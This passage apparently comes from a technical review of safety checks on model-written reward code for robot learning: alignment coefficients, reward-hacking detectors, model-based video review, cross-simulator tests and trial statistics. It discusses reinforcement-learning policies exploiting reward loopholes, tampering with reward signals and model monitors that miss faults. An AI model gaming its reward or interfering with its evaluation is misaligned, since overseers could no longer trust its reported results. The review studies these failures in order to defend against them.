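RHyVE measures task success, not safety, but early safety tests probably have the same weakness. A policy that can barely move hasn't yet learned to exploit the loopholes in its reward, so a reward may pass an early test even if the worst behavior it encourages appears only once the robot becomes competent.

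### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

Another check needs no training at all. A person compares recorded rollouts, the reward code scores the same rollouts, and a program counts how often the two agree. Muslimani and colleagues turn the count into a single number, the trajectory alignment coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q). The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

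Their example is a self-driving car whose reward gives a safe trip 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, although most people would rather leave the car parked. The other five of the six possible comparisons agree with human judgment, so σ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 points to correct the ranking.

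Adding potential-based shaping to the reward doesn't change the coefficient, provided the compared runs start from the same distribution of states and, strictly speaking, continue indefinitely. This is useful because such shaping doesn't change which policy is best either.

When the 11 practitioners also saw this coefficient for each reward, they chose the better reward 93% of the time instead of 65%. Adding a chart of the two rankings raised accuracy slightly, to 95%. They also found the task less demanding. However, the "expert" ranking came from the same performance measure that later decided which reward was better. The study therefore shows that people can learn what a ranking contains far better from the coefficient than from reading code, but not what happens when the ranking leaves something out.

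*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a harder task, had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the total reward for each recorded run, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six practitioners' rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for policies trained on the other five's rewards.

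The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). The average and standard error for the group of five match a case in which one person's reward worked every time and the other four people's rewards never did. Even with the coefficient, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average, and more than a third of the resulting landings missed the pad.

A single average is a weak test of safety because one dangerous error barely lowers it. Twelve rollouts, for example, make 66 pairs. If a reward orders 65 of them correctly but ranks a dangerous rollout above a safe one in the other, σ is still 0.97. A stricter rule would reject any reward that reverses a comparison marked as critical, whatever its average.

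The recordings also have to contain the bad behavior. DrEureka's three-term reward may well have scored the dragging gait above the upright one, and a person comparing videos of the two would surely have ranked them the other way. But to catch the fault before training, someone would have needed a recording of a dragging robot before training had produced one. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behavior from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid world, 12 such runs gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200, but a robot with a dozen or more joints can misbehave in many more ways.

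The Gran Turismo system uses a simpler version of the coefficient to save computing time. GPT-4o writes more rewards than the system can train drivers on, so the system uses only those that agree best with earlier preferences. This filter can't work in the first round because there are no earlier preferences. Later preferences come from a vision-language model that compares videos of the trained drivers, so the filter measures agreement with that model, not with a person.

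The system also averages the reward over each recording instead of adding it up, because the recordings differ in length. That makes sense for a long race, but for a walking robot it would hide most of the reward lost by falling.

### Automatic detectors of exploitation

Some programs check for reward hacking during training. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Shihab, Akter and Sharma combined six detectors and tested them on Atari games, simulated robots, grid worlds and environments designed to invite cheating. Two of the detectors compare the reward used in training with a separate measure of the true objective. They raise an alarm if the ratio between the two departs from its normal value or their correlation drops by more than 0.5. Others check for unusual sequences of actions, strange patterns in the reward, implausible scores and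 attempts to tamper with the reward calculation.

Three experts labeled 2,156 episodes and judged that 21.3% involved reward hacking. The combined detectors caught 81.7% of hacking cases (recall), and 78.4% of their alarms were correct (precision). If these rates hold for the whole labeled set, the detectors caught about 375 cases, missed 84 and raised 103 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 6% among normal episodes.

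| Type of hacking | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the letter of the reward but not its intent | 82.3% | 87.1% |
| Optimizing a poor stand-in for the objective | 78.9% | 83.4% |
| Systematically unusual behavior | 77.6% | 81.2% |
| Exploiting bugs in the environment | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Interfering with the reward signal | 72.1% | 74.8% |
| Changing the agent's own reward processing | 81.2% | 84.7% |

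Most alarms would be false if hacking were rare. If only 2% of episodes involved hacking, the same detectors would raise about 163 correct alarms and 600 false ones in 10,000 episodes. Raising the alarm threshold improves precision to roughly 85–90% but lowers recall to 65–70%.

A more serious limitation for reward code is that the method needs a well-defined true objective, as Shihab and colleagues acknowledge. If DrEureka's speed score had served as the objective for the robot dog, the reward and the objective would both have been high during the dragging gait, leaving no gap for the two comparison detectors to flag. A measure that included posture might have exposed the problem, but anyone who had thought of it could have put it in the fitness score. The detector for unusual actions doesn't need an objective, but it needs examples of normal behavior, and a robot that drags its hip from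 early in training may supply the wrong ones.

Shihab and colleagues found that hacking usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800, when agents had become capable enough to discover it, which fits the concern about early tests. However, the study describes the 2,156 labeled episodes as free of hacking in one place and as 21.3% hacking in another, so its comparison with standard anomaly detectors is hard to trust.

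### Video review by a model

In the Gran Turismo system, GPT-4.1 reviews each round of trained drivers. It receives driving data and video at ten frames per second for two drivers at a time and chooses the better one. After it has compared every pair (28 comparisons for eight drivers), a statistical model turns the choices into a ranking. A person then watches only the top driver and writes comments for the next round. The team used this process to produce drivers competitive with GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing program, without giving the search a fitness score.

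Choosing between two drivers is often easier than giving one an absolute score. But a comparison always has a winner, even when both drivers have the same fault. The person at the end can still catch that fault if it is visible, but not if GPT-4.1 has already rejected a safer driver that the person never sees.

The video review and the earlier filter are also not independent, because the filter relies on GPT-4.1's past choices. Suppose each check misses 20% of bad rewards. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both, but if both checks miss the same rewards, 20% would.

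During the search, GPT-4.1 judges drivers that have trained for 300 epochs, while the final driver trains for 1,500. A driver could learn to exploit its reward after GPT-4.1's last review, so the final driver needs its own inspection.

The record of such reviews for robots is not reassuring. GPT-5 made mistakes on real-robot clips, and a humanoid that never scored a basket received full marks. Both cases concerned visible outcomes, which should be easier to judge than force or strain.

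### A second simulator

Simulators calculate contact and motor behavior differently, so a gait that exploits a quirk of one may fail in another. Yao and colleagues train policies in Isaac Gym, then test them in MuJoCo or Gazebo. Their basic and strict safety checks use data from these tests.

The accuracy of the checks was measured by judging by hand how each of 240 policies per robot behaved in simulation. The last column of this table can be calculated from the other figures and the share of policies that passed.

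| Robot and level | Passing policies that were safe | Safe policies that passed | Unsafe policies that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, basic | 94.3% | 96.4% | about 8% |
| H1, basic | 100% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Turin, basic | 97.6% | 96.1% | about 3% |
| P1, strict | 100% | 92.6% | 0% |
| H1, strict | 93.3% | 84.0% | about 2% |
| Turin, strict | 83.8% | 93.9% | about 3% |

These are good results, and they are the most direct measurements of a safety check on model-written rewards in any of these studies. Even so, about one in six of the Turin policies that passed the strict check was not safe. Only about 14% of all the Turin policies met the strict standard, so the few unsafe ones that passed the check were a noticeable share of all that passed. A better prompt or reward would lower that share even if the check stayed the same.

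The human judgments make the table weaker evidence, because torque is hard to judge by eye. If both simulators leave out the same effect, such as motor heating, their agreement gives no information about that effect.

Yao and colleagues compared simulation with reality for the P1, a small robot that walks on two pointed feet. Its scores for following a speed command were 0.89 in Isaac Gym, 0.91 in Gazebo and 0.85 in reality, so Gazebo, the second simulator, predicted real performance reasonably well. But both simulators underestimated how difficult it is to stand still on pointed feet. The penalty on that task was 5.35 in Isaac Gym and 6.16 in Gazebo, but 11.20 in reality, where the robot stood still for only 5.8 of the required 30 seconds.

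Changing the physics within one simulator is an alternative that takes less work. It can reveal that a policy works only at one level of friction or motor strength, but like DrEureka's tolerance test, it misses strained motors if it checks only whether the robot does its task.

### Supervised trials on hardware

AnyBipe puts a policy on the physical P1 only after the policy passes the basic check. A person watches and can stop the robot, and the system records any stop as a failure. The robot's sensors also record joint positions, speeds and torques, which a video would not show. Yao and colleagues show the best policy walking on carpet, hard and soft ground, and stairs, but don't give a failure rate.

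The strict check produces warnings but doesn't block a trial. In the second round of the P1 search, the best policy had warnings for high total torque and a tilted body, and it apparently still ran on the real robot. Letting a policy run despite warnings may be acceptable for a short supervised test, but it would be a poor rule for everyday use, because motor protection often reacts only after the strain has begun.

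A few clean trials prove surprisingly little. If a robot fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
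| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A robot that fails once in every 20 runs on average has a 36% chance of completing 20 trials without failing. A robot working all day could repeat its task hundreds of times, so it would probably fail on the first day.

The calculation applies to any kind of failure that someone can recognize, but the trials must resemble real use and be independent of one another. Twenty runs on the same dry laboratory floor are weak evidence of how the robot will behave on a wet one. They also would not reveal gradual wear in a gearbox, which may cause no failure until much later.

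Choosing a policy by its trial record makes the evidence weaker still. Suppose a team has 16 policies that each fail in 30% of trials, and it tests each one three times. On average, five or six will pass all three trials. The team therefore needs to test its chosen policy in new trials and count only those.

Results with some failures are uncertain too. In HARBOR, the robot lifted the box in 8 of 10 real trials, which is compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%. Those trials measured lifting, so they don't give a rate for unsafe motion.

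None of these studies reports how often a reward that passed its checks later caused unsafe behavior in real use. AnyBipe's error rates come closest, but they describe policies in simulation. Measuring the real rate would require running many approved policies trained on different rewards, not just one policy many times, and recording torque and impact forces as well as falls. If one approved policy in 20 were unsafe, a team would have to test 59 policies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe policy.
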